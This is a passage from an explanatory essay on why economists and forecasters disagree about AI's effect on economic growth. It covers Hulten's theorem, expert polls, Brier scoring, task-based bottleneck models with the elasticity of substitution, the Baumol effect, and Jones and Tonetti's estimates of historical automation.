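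Acemoglu has not become more optimistic since. In April 2026 he said that widespread automation will not arrive in the next few years, contrary to the predictions of the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*). Two months later, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) still gave his estimate as roughly 0.55 per cent over the decade.

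These are judgements about how AI will develop, and Hulten's theorem neither supports nor contradicts them. Someone who expects faster progress can enter larger numbers in the same formula.

### What the formula leaves out

Most of the inputs describe AI as it was in about 2023. The OECD economists rated tasks by what that year's language models could do, alone or with extra software built around them. Many of the measured savings come from trials of early tools such as ChatGPT-3.5 and the first versions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The resulting forecasts are reasonable estimates of what such tools will add as more firms use them, but they are of little use for predicting the effects of machines that could do most work.

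Larger inputs don't fully solve the problem, because the theorem is accurate only for small changes. Suppose AI cuts the cost of 4.6 per cent of the economy by 15.4 per cent. Productivity rises by 0.71 per cent if people need all tasks in fixed proportions, and by 0.84 per cent if they can easily use more of the cheaper tasks in place of others (an elasticity of substitution of 2). For a change this small, the ease of substitution makes too little difference to matter.

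If AI cut the cost of tasks making up 60 per cent of the economy by 90 per cent, the theorem would give a productivity gain of 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent. Productivity would actually reach 2.2 times its old level if tasks had to be used in fixed proportions, and 6.4 times if they could easily replace one another. For a change this large, the result depends mostly on how well cheap tasks can replace expensive ones, which the theorem leaves out.

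The formula also has an upper limit. If AI did all human work for nothing, and labour made up 57 per cent of all costs, TFP would rise by 57 per cent, or less than 6 points a year over ten years. No choice of inputs can produce growth of 30 per cent a year for a decade, because the formula adds up savings on a fixed set of tasks and leaves out the reinvestment and automated research that drive growth in the fast-growth models. Aghion and Bunel excluded AI's effect on research from their calculation, though they wrote that this effect could permanently raise growth by an amount that is difficult to quantify.

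## Why do economists answer with objections and forecasters with numbers?

Economists who use Hulten's theorem publish growth figures, so economists are not averse to numbers in general. But most papers on the long-run effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, give no growth forecast for the next decade. In his conference notes, *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) could name only two concrete economic forecasts that assume AGI: Korinek and Suh's, and one from Epoch AI's model. In Epoch's forecast, machines can do all work by 2034 and world output has grown tenfold by then, or about 29 per cent a year from 2025.

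### What economists expect of a claim

A theorist states assumptions and proves what follows from them. The proof is valid whether the assumptions come true in 2030 or never, so it doesn't need a date. Trammell and Korinek, for example, left open how likely full automation is. Anyone who wants a forecast has to add a date, and economists may take that date from people outside their field, as Korinek and Suh did from Hinton.

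In applied work, economists usually want a model fitted to data, and nobody has data on an economy in which machines do most jobs. Some economists give this as their reason for not taking a position. In *AI and Productivity Growth*, a 2023 poll of prominent economists by the Clark Center at the University of Chicago, Caroline Hoxby of Stanford chose "uncertain" and rated her confidence in that answer at 10, the maximum. She wrote that the question calls for an analysis of the whole economy and that she had not seen a convincing one. In another Clark Center poll, *AI, Innovation and Society*, Karl Whelan of University College Dublin made the broader complaint that economists have no great models of what determines productivity.

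Economists who do publish forecasts also try to stay close to the data. According to Cunningham's summaries, IMF economists who applied Acemoglu's method to Europe looked five years ahead instead of ten, because the method does not capture longer-term transformation. Arnon left out new products and quality improvements. These limits are sensible for a forecast about current tools, but they exclude some of the main ways AI could change growth a lot.

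Past growth gives economists another reason for caution. US income per person has grown at close to 2 per cent a year for about 150 years, even as the country adopted electricity, cars and computers. A forecast of 2 per cent made in 1900 for the next century would have been very accurate. Several economists in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. But extrapolating from the previous century in 1750 would have missed the Industrial Revolution. The trend is a good guide only while its causes persist. One of those causes is that reinvestment cannot enlarge the workforce, and the fast-growth models assume that this limit will disappear.

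Besiroglu, who now runs the company Mechanize, also thinks economists rely too heavily on the post-war trend. In a talk at Stanford in October 2025, reported in Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, he added that economists tend to study existing technologies becoming cheaper and more widespread, and neglect new capabilities. The low forecasts support the second point, since most of their inputs come from the tools of about 2023. The first is harder to test, because an economist may forecast 2 per cent out of habit or after considering the alternatives.

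Economists also have reason to distrust their fitted models when the economy changes. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one government policy can break down under another, because people change their behaviour. In the 1960s, for instance, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When governments accepted more inflation, hoping to keep unemployment low, workers came to expect rising prices and demanded higher wages, and the relationship broke down.

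Lucas was writing about policy, but his warning extends naturally to a technology that changes what firms can buy in place of workers. Data on lathes and spreadsheets may be a poor guide to how easily robots could replace people. The warning applies just as much to extrapolating 2 per cent growth, so it justifies wide uncertainty more than low forecasts. It may explain economists' reluctance, but that is conjecture, and none of the comments in the Clark Center's US polls on AI and growth mentions it. The common suspicion that economists avoid speculative forecasts because journals don't reward them is plausible, but it is also conjecture that the polls cannot confirm.

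### What the polls ask

The question's format also matters. In late 2025 the Clark Center asked its US and European panels whether adopting AI would bring "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. Panel members could agree, disagree or say they were uncertain. A similar question in 2023 asked how ten years of AI use would affect growth over the following two decades.

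| Poll | Agree or strongly agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| US panel, 2023 | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| US panel, late 2025 | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| European panel, late 2025 | 44% | 50% | 6% |

These shares give more weight to economists who were more confident of their answers. Without that weighting, 18 members of the US panel agreed in 2023, 19 were uncertain and one disagreed. The results hardly changed in two years, but the later question required the effect to arrive much sooner, so the economists may have become slightly more optimistic.

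Neither question defined "substantial". Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute, who agreed in 2025, took it to mean raising productivity growth by at least half a percentage point, which he thought AI was more likely than not to do. Half a point a year makes output about 5 per cent higher after a decade. A colleague who expected growth of 20 per cent a year would have given the same answer, and the results would not have distinguished the two views.

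Readers cannot tell from the panel members' objections how they voted. In 2023 Kenneth Judd of Stanford warned that adoption would be slow because people dislike change, but agreed that growth would rise substantially. Steven Kaplan of Chicago warned about regulation and was uncertain. Eric Maskin of Harvard expected AI to raise growth very substantially in the end, but he was also uncertain because he thought it might take longer than ten years.

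Another question in the 2023 poll was whether AI would affect growth substantially more than the internet had. Eight economists agreed, five disagreed and 25 were uncertain, six more than on the first question. The comparison may have been hard to judge partly because economists still dispute how much the internet affected productivity.

The Clark Center's 2026 poll *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* used the same format for employment. Almost two thirds of the US panel were uncertain whether AI would raise unemployment substantially within ten years. The most widely supported proposition, with 69 per cent in favour, was that AI would make the returns to education more uncertain.

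Economists give numbers when researchers ask for them. The academic economists in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* all answered with growth rates. Besiroglu cited a survey of leading growth economists, including Angus Deaton, Charles Jones and Robert Gordon, who expected world growth of about 2 per cent a year over the coming century. Most gave a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1 to 4 per cent. This is a much stronger claim than any comment in the Clark Center polls, since it allows at most a 10 per cent chance of growth outside that range. The polls therefore lack numbers partly because of how the centre words its questions.

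### How forecasters keep score

Forecasting tournaments and websites such as Metaculus score people on their predictions, so participants have to state a probability or a range. One common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose that three people consider whether US GDP will grow by more than 5 per cent in 2032.

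| Answer | Score if growth is above 5% | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| "20 per cent likely" | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| "3 per cent likely" | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| "Bottlenecks will matter" | none | none |

Forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening can expect a score of 0.16 if she says so. Saying 5 per cent to sound cautious would worsen her expected score to 0.18, and saying 50 per cent to sound bold would worsen it to 0.25.

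The third answer cannot be scored because it gives no probability. If growth in 2032 is 2.5 per cent, the speaker can point to the bottlenecks that held it down. If growth is 12 per cent, she can reply that it would have been 20 per cent without bottlenecks. Either reply might be true. To make the claim testable, she would have to say something like "there is a 90 per cent chance that growth stays below 5 per cent".

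Economists can make a doubt testable without giving a probability. William Nordhaus of Yale, the one panel member who disagreed in 2023, had earlier worked out the statistical signs to expect if a singularity were approaching, including faster growth and a rising share of income for capital. According to Cunningham, he found little evidence that one was approaching.

Scoring explains the habits of people in tournaments better than it explains the best-known growth forecasts. Davidson's probability of explosive growth runs to 2100, so nobody will be able to score it for decades if growth stays ordinary. Many other forecasts are conditional, and a forecast of growth given full automation cannot be scored if full automation never happens. Even a scored forecast provides limited evidence by itself. If one forecaster sees a 3 per cent chance that growth in 2032 will be at least 5 per cent, and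 another sees a 20 per cent chance, growth below 5 per cent will give the first a better score but favour her view by only about 1.2 to 1 (0.97 divided by 0.80).

Davidson probably had a more practical reason to give numbers. He worked for Open Philanthropy, which had to decide how much to spend on preparing for advanced AI.

Scoring forecasters on their accuracy does not raise their growth forecasts. Cunningham found that forecasters on Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI but fairly flat economic trends. The most accurate forecasters in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected no faster growth than the economists did.

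### Why decisions need magnitudes

An objection without a magnitude, such as "bottlenecks will slow things down", is compatible with annual growth of either 3 or 15 per cent, since growth without bottlenecks might have been 4 per cent in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. The difference matters a great deal to a finance ministry. If a government's debt equals one year's GDP and stays constant in real terms, after ten years it will be 74 per cent of GDP with annual growth of 3 per cent, and 25 per cent of GDP with annual growth of 15 per cent.

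Probabilities matter because a policy can be worth its cost at one probability and not at another. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a support scheme for displaced workers that would save $200 billion if growth took off. The scheme is worth its cost if the chance of a takeoff is above 5 per cent. An adviser who calls a takeoff unlikely might mean 1 per cent or 20 per cent, so the government still can't tell whether to fund it.

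Cunningham compared the situation to early 2020, when governments deciding on lockdowns needed a clear idea of what would happen without them. He wanted explicit forecasts of wages, employment, land prices and incomes in different countries. One of his suggestions was to pay a couple of dozen economics graduate students to write five-page forecasts, with prizes for the most convincing.

The Federal Reserve faced a question of this kind in early 2026. Kevin Warsh, President Trump's choice to lead it, had called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes" (GlobeSt, 2026) and argued that the extra output would let the Fed cut interest rates without raising inflation. Whether he is right depends on how large the productivity gain is and how soon it comes.

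This time the Clark Center and the Financial Times asked economists how large AI's effects would be. Almost 60 per cent of the 45 who replied expected AI to lower inflation by less than 0.2 percentage points over two years, according to a passage quoted in the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. They expected an equally small fall in the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. An economist could accept all of Warsh's long-run claims about AI and still reject his case for cutting rates now.

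### The case for each habit

Economists can fairly reply that a number often looks better supported than it is. In Epoch AI's model, a planner chooses investment to maximise the lifetime welfare of a typical household, and the best choice for 2025 was about $25 trillion in AI. The Clark Center's column on its 2025 poll put the largest technology companies' planned investment at around $5 trillion in total by 2030. Readers who see only "30 per cent growth by 2035" will not know that it comes from a model with far more investment than these companies plan.

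Besiroglu's calculation at Stanford has a similar weakness. He said a $50,000 data-centre chip could earn back its price within a year, so the machine workforce could double annually. Like his earlier calculation with Erdil, the calculation assumes software as efficient as the brain, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

An objection can also be right about a mechanism when nobody knows how large its effect is. An economist who said in 1995 that firms would need many years to reorganise around the internet would have been correct. Any figure she attached would have been mostly guesswork, so leaving it out would arguably have been more honest.

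The best argument for giving a number anyway is that other people can correct it. Davidson's inputs multiply to a 27 per cent chance of explosive growth, and one of them is a 75 per cent chance that no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it. A critic who thinks bottlenecks are far more likely can replace 75 per cent with 25 and get 9 per cent. Both then know that their estimates differ by a factor of three and which input is responsible. A critic who says only that Davidson underrates bottlenecks may be just as right, but nobody can tell how far apart the two are.

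This argument works only if forecasters publish their inputs. Besiroglu also mentioned that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a 40 per cent chance that there will be a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures most of its energy) by 2040. The outcome will be known by then, but an economist who sees only the figure has no inputs to correct.

### The profession's shift in 2026

By 2026 more economists were treating very large effects from AI as a serious possibility. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* quoted Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, who worked on *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, as saying that economists "are certainly taking AI seriously".

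On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a joint statement. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), lists the organisers as Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Cunningham and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Two days later, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), the list had nearly 2,000 names and included economists as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen.

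The text, which Axios reprinted in full, is a few sentences long. The signatories wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They named job losses among the risks and higher living standards among the opportunities, and called for research and new institutions.

The statement contains no growth rate or probability, so someone could sign it whether they put the chance of such a transformation at 2 per cent or 80 per cent. Acemoglu signed it a month after Lichtenberg reported that Acemoglu's estimate was still roughly 0.55 per cent over the decade. Signing was consistent with that estimate, because he had always allowed for large uncertainty, and in the announcement he stressed the need to redirect AI for the benefit of workers and society. The statement is evidence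 that economists consider the subject urgent, but not that they have raised their forecasts.

Some economists are trying to supply the missing numbers. In a working paper that ProMarket described the same month, Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron argued that economists' forecasts vary so widely because researchers estimate growth, jobs and prices separately and concentrate on what AI can do today. Their model estimates all three together and predicts falling prices, about 20 million lost American jobs and a long-run output gain of roughly $2 trillion. The effect on annual growth depends on how long that gain takes to arrive. With US GDP at about $31 trillion, it would add roughly 0.6 percentage points a year over ten years, or 0.2 over thirty.

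## What does a bottleneck do to growth in a formal model?

The task model can quantify Benjamin Jones's objection that better technology leaves people struggling with whatever it does not do. It treats output as the joint product of many tasks, which people or machines can do. An economist can then assume that machines make some tasks free and calculate how much the remaining tasks limit output.

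### The task model

Suppose that an economy has many equally important tasks, and let X be the amount of a task that gets done. Total output is

Y = (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ per cent more of it relative to the other.

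With two tasks and one unit of each, output is 1 for any value of σ. The table shows how output changes as the amount of the first task rises and the second stays at one unit.

| σ | Output with 10 units of the first task | With 1,000 units | With an unlimited amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | unlimited |

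When σ is below 1, the exponent ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks towards zero as X grows. With an unlimited amount of X, the scarce task alone determines output. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and X^ρ grows without limit as X grows.

Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. Michael Kremer's 1993 model of them is named after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of a desktop computer, which has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s but doesn't make its owner 100 million times as productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

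Some economists use "bottleneck" more broadly. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) reproduces Pascual Restrepo's definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task or the value of one more unit of it. If σ is exactly 1, human work can meet this definition because wages rise without limit, even though human work does not cap output.

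### How high is the ceiling?

Suppose that people do all the tasks at first, with the same number of workers on each and one unit of output from each. Machines then make a share β of the tasks free and unlimited. Those tasks drop out of the average, which leaves

Y = (1−β)^(1/ρ) = (1−β)^(σ/(σ−1))

This assumes that the displaced workers do nothing else. If they spread out evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 1/(1−β) times as many workers and produces that much more. Multiplying by this factor gives

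Y = (1−β)^(1/(σ−1))

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, workers stay put | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

The lower value of σ is the baseline that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, chose for the American economy.

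The largest ceilings in the table are much harder to approach than the low ones. With 99 per cent of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, output reaches half its ceiling of 10,000 only when machines do about 10,000 times the original amount of every automated task. Until then, the economy is short of machines as well as workers. With half of the tasks automated at the same σ, machines that do ten times the original amount bring output to 3.3, out of a possible 4.

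In a talk with the same title as his essay, Charles Jones said that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. With σ at 0.3, output would be 2.3 times as high if the workers from those 17 links stayed idle and 15 times as high if they moved to the other three. His claim therefore depends heavily on what the displaced workers do.

### Would unlimited software make an economy rich?

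Real tasks differ in importance, so Jones and Tonetti measure a task by its share of GDP, s. If the task becomes free and unlimited and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software multiplies GDP by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 per cent. Jones gave this figure in his talk and stated a general rule that an unlimited amount of a task raises GDP by the task's share. The rule is a good approximation only when the share is small and σ is near 0.5. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited software raises GDP by 0.7 per cent when σ is 0.25 and by 6 per cent when it is 0.75.

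They also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they assume earns half of labour income and so accounts for a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, output rises by about 19 per cent. Conversable Economist describes this as the gain from replacing half of all economic inputs, but replacing half of all inputs would raise output by 35 per cent.

The calculation leaves out what the former office workers do next. If they move into the remaining jobs, double the amount of labour there and work as well as the people already in those jobs, output rises by 48 per cent instead of 19, even with no additional machines for those jobs. Retraining a tax lawyer as an electrician takes years, so the increase may be closer to 19 per cent at first and to 48 per cent later.

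### The Baumol effect

Farming's shrinking share of the economy is an example of the Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. The effect follows from σ being below 1, because the price of the improving product then falls by more than its quantity rises.

Suppose two sectors each make up half of the economy, σ is 0.5, and only the first sector improves, by 20 per cent a year. A sector's contribution to growth is its share of spending times its growth rate.

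| Years from the start | Output of the first sector | Its share of spending | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% a year |
| 13 | 10 | 9% | 1.8% a year |
| 38 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.02% a year |

After 13 years the first sector's output has risen tenfold, but its price relative to the other sector's has fallen to a hundredth of its initial level. Its share of spending has therefore fallen so far that its 20 per cent growth hardly affects total growth. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers likewise earn a smaller share of US business income than they did in 2000.

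### A ceiling on output and a ceiling on growth

A bottleneck puts a ceiling on the level of output. The growth rate depends on how quickly output approaches that ceiling and how quickly the ceiling rises. The next table shows the same gain spread over different periods. The rates are yearly averages and are in addition to ordinary growth.

| Total gain | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
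|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 4 times | 15% | 7% | 3% |
| 100 times | 58% | 26% | 10% |

If half of all tasks remain bottlenecks, σ is 0.5 and workers move into those tasks, output can rise to at most four times its initial level. Whether growth will be 3 per cent or 15 also depends on when output approaches that ceiling.

Even explosive growth can continue for a while before output reaches the ceiling. Growth of 30 per cent a year for ten years multiplies output by 13.8. If workers move to the remaining tasks, the ceiling is high enough to allow this once 73 per cent of tasks are free with σ at 0.5, or 84 per cent with σ at 0.3. If workers stay put and σ is 0.3, 99.8 per cent of tasks must be free. These shares are minimums, because reaching the ceiling within a decade would also require an enormous number of machines.

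Jones and Tonetti discuss an economy in which machines can never do 5 per cent of tasks. Growth there eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which is probably very low. Before that, output could rise 72-fold if σ is 0.3 and workers move between tasks. If the rise took 30 years, growth would average 15 per cent a year. The permanent bottleneck determines the eventual growth rate, but we can infer little from it about growth during those 30 years.

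### Gradual and full automation

In the examples so far, machines take over a fixed set of tasks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose arguments appear above, let that set expand in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017).

In their main example, firms automate a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks every year. The number of human tasks shrinks steadily without reaching zero. As workers crowd into fewer tasks, the ceiling rises at a yearly rate of about

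θ / (1−σ)

With σ at 0.5, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year makes output grow by 2 per cent a year, and automating 5 per cent makes it grow by about 10 per cent. Human work is a bottleneck in every year, but output still grows for ever.

Aghion and colleagues simulated the case with 2 per cent growth. Capital's share of income rises from zero to about a third and stays there. Machines end up doing nearly everything, but workers still earn the other two thirds because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive. The model therefore reproduces the steady growth and steady income shares of the twentieth century even though machines take over one task after another.

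This steady growth occurs only if machines do not improve and automation does not run too far ahead of investment. If automation does run too far ahead, capital's share rises towards 100 per cent, labour stops limiting output, and the economy grows by reinvestment alone. If machines improve, either growth or capital's share usually rises over time. Aghion and colleagues wrote that economists did not know enough about how automation responds to incentives to say which outcome to expect.

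In Aghion and colleagues' model, fully automating production and research leads to the same explosive growth as in the models behind the highest forecasts. When σ is below 1, explosive growth requires machines to take over every task, because any fixed share left to people eventually limits growth. When σ is exactly 1, automating half of the tasks in production and half in research can be enough.

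### Bottlenecks inside research

Research also consists of tasks, such as reading, planning, calculating and running experiments. If σ between these tasks is below 1, automating a fixed share of them once does not permanently raise growth, as long as ideas keep getting harder to find. Aghion and colleagues call this a level effect.

A level effect of this kind can be very large. Suppose that machines make 90 per cent of research tasks free overnight, that researchers move to the remaining tasks, and that σ is 0.5. Research input then rises a hundredfold. Suppose also that λ is 1 and φ is −2, the values that Jones and Tonetti use, which correspond to returns to research of one third. If technology had been growing by 1 per cent a year, it now grows by an average of about 13 per cent a year in the first decade and 3 per cent in the second, then drifts back towards 1 per cent. In the end, technology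 is 4.6 times as advanced as it would have been without the automation.

Research can also be slow after full automation if the easy discoveries have already been made. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where a better fisherman "wouldn't change what is in the pond". An AI that absorbs far more knowledge than a person may still avoid a separate problem, which is that people need longer and longer training to reach the frontier of a field.

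They apply the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. If physical tasks are essential, even unlimited self-improvement at cognitive tasks has only a modest direct effect on output. Output takes off only if the AI can also find ways to make physical work vastly more productive, which depends on engineering and physics rather than on σ.

### What could loosen the limit?

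#### Workers who move

With 90 per cent of tasks free and σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 10 if no displaced workers move, 55 if half of them do and 100 if all of them do. Workers can sometimes move to the remaining tasks without changing jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more, since reading scans is only part of their work. Software that reads scans leaves them more time for the rest.

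The formula assumes that twice as many workers produce twice as much, which is plausible for house-building. But doubling the staff of a five-year drug trial does not let it finish in half the time, because it has to measure how patients fare after five years. Licences, long training and distance can also keep displaced workers out of the scarce tasks, at least for some years.

#### Innovation aimed at the scarce task

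Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey objects that inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the rewards are highest. The Baumol effect, in which spending shifts toward scarce tasks, supports his objection. Doubling productivity in a task that takes up 1 per cent of spending has little value, but the same improvement is very valuable once a scarce task takes up 90 per cent.

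*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they collect data. When σ is at most 1, automation keeps spreading to new tasks fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect, so capital's share of income rises. The machines at the edge of what can be automated improve about as quickly as those behind them, unlike in a world where computers improve rapidly and everything else stagnates.

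But high rewards do not guarantee quick results. Although driving is a huge market, engineers are still working on self-driving cars more than twenty years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for them in 2005. Jones uses this example to argue that explosive growth could develop slowly.

#### New ways of working

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the list of tasks never changes, though people can find new ways to do them. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. A business could escape the limit set by a scarce task by redesigning its work so that it no longer needs the task, but the model rules this out because its list of essential tasks is fixed.

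The model also treats people and machines as substitutes in each task. Coey suggests that they may often do a task together. If AI let every remaining worker do twice as much, the ceiling would double. If it did so in only half of the remaining tasks and σ were 0.5, the ceiling would rise by a third, because the other half would be the bottleneck. Coey acknowledges that he has proposed changes to the model without building a new one, so nobody can yet calculate a growth rate from them.

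Joint work between humans and AI raises output least where people pay for human attention itself. A kindergarten teacher with an excellent AI assistant can prepare lessons faster, but parents may still want one adult for every eight children.

#### Limits that are not human

Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once no bottleneck consists of human labour. This is correct for labour, because firms could build more robots for whichever task is scarce. But σ still matters for inputs that reinvestment can't easily increase. In the same post, Bayesian Investor expects limits such as energy to constrain growth after 2030.

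Some of these limits come from nature. Aghion and colleagues note that computers had become roughly 100 billion times as fast since the Second World War, while power plants had improved only modestly and thermodynamics leaves them little room to improve further. Firms can still build more power plants, so a limit on efficiency need not limit the supply of energy, but land is harder to add.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* separates tasks that are expensive to automate from tasks that machines can never do. High costs alone can keep people at work if computing power has a maximum. If it grows without limit, human work remains necessary only if machines can never do at least one essential physical task.

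## How much do bottlenecks slow growth when they are measured?

Jones and Tonetti made the main attempt to work out the growth path that the bottleneck objection implies. They measured how fast machines have taken over tasks in the United States since 1950, took a value of σ from published estimates, and used both to simulate growth over the next two centuries. In their draft of 29 March 2026, they warn that the numbers may change. The numbers had already changed a good deal since January, and some had changed again by May.

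### Three kinds of productivity

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives each task to a machine or a worker, whichever is cheaper. TFP can then grow because machines get better at their tasks, because workers get better at theirs, or for other reasons, such as higher quality. If machines improve by m per cent a year, workers by w and everything else by z, then

TFP growth = w + z + s·(m − w)

where s is capital's share of income. The switch from worker to machine adds nothing by itself, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, when the machine improves faster than the worker would have. A farm that buys a harvester at the break-even price saves little that year but benefits from every better harvester that follows.

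Official statistics don't separate m from w, so Jones and Tonetti work them out in steps. They start from labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per unit of labour adjusted for changes in labour's share of income. In private business it grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023. Some of that growth came from automation, because the same workforce could concentrate on fewer tasks. In the model this effect is at least

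x / (1−σ)

where x is the automation rate, the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With x at 1.7 per cent and σ at 0.3, the effect is 2.4 points. Subtracting it from 2.3 leaves about −0.1 per cent a year for w and z together, so neither better workers nor other improvements added anything on balance. TFP nevertheless grew by 1.2 per cent a year, and capital's share averaged 35 per cent. Machines must therefore have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than workers. The gap is at least 3.2 points in all the industries they studied, and 9.5 in computers.

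These figures are minimums only if newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. Jones and Tonetti base this assumption on Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines. Long calculations, for example, took clerks many hours and were among the first tasks to be computerised. The assumption is plausible, but Jones and Tonetti leave testing it to later research.

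The finding that workers have hardly improved since 1950 excludes gains from better education, which the official figures count separately. Jones and Tonetti defend it by asking how much better today's graduates would be at inverting a matrix without a computer. The economist Alwyn Young documented in 2025 that capital-augmenting productivity, the corresponding measure for machines, has been falling, by about 1 per cent a year in private business, although machines have obviously improved. Jones and Tonetti's model helps explain this puzzle, because in the model automation lowers the measure by spreading the available capital over more tasks.

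### Measuring automation with ChatGPT

No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it using ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes a report. They call this measurement "heroic". They asked the tool to list about 150 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. Averaged over all tasks, its answers imply that machines did a third of the work in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

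The historical result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. If the true rate is half that estimate, the minimum gap between machines and workers falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and in software it becomes negative. At half the rate, machines would have done about 64 per cent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81, and that would be hard to rule out from industry histories.

Changing σ cannot reduce the gap that far. When Jones and Tonetti presented *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) in January, they reported a gap of 1.2 points with σ at zero, its lowest possible value. They also planned to improve on the ChatGPT measure soon.

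The choice of tasks may bias the answers too. Jones and Tonetti asked for tasks that businesses already did in 1950, which leaves out newer work such as repairing computers. If people do most of the newer work, the list overstates automation. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version of the model in which new goods bring new tasks, and got many of the same predictions.

### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

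Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the third of tasks they already did. Because of the Baumol effect, those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, whereas it actually rose to 42 per cent. Further improvements in machines would then have hardly affected total output. TFP growth would have been about 1 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of at least 87 per cent.

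In the estimates for individual industries, automation stops in 1987, so the loss has less time to build up. The loss is 57 per cent of TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50 per cent in retail and software, and 20 per cent in computers.

The calculation assumes that machines and workers would have improved at the same rates without further automation. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would presumably have shifted. If inventors had worked harder on other ways to raise output, the loss would have been smaller.

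Automation's contribution to growth also depends on what one counts. It is zero if one counts only the moment of switching to machines, and most of TFP growth if one also counts all the later improvement in those machines. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), which summarizes a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts it at around half.

### Which value of σ?

Nobody observes σ between tasks directly. Economists have more often estimated how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. That elasticity should be higher than σ, because when wages rise firms can also automate tasks that people used to do. Estimates of it are therefore upper bounds on σ.

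Jones and Tonetti cite three estimates of the elasticity of substitution. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues combined many earlier studies and argued for an average of 0.3. Young found 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3. The estimates support a value well below 1, but because they are upper bounds, they are compatible with 0.1 too.

Computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s to 3.0 per cent. This is separate evidence against a σ above 1, which should have made the share rise.

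In January, Jones and Tonetti had used 0.5. The change accounts for most of the difference between the drafts' historical results.

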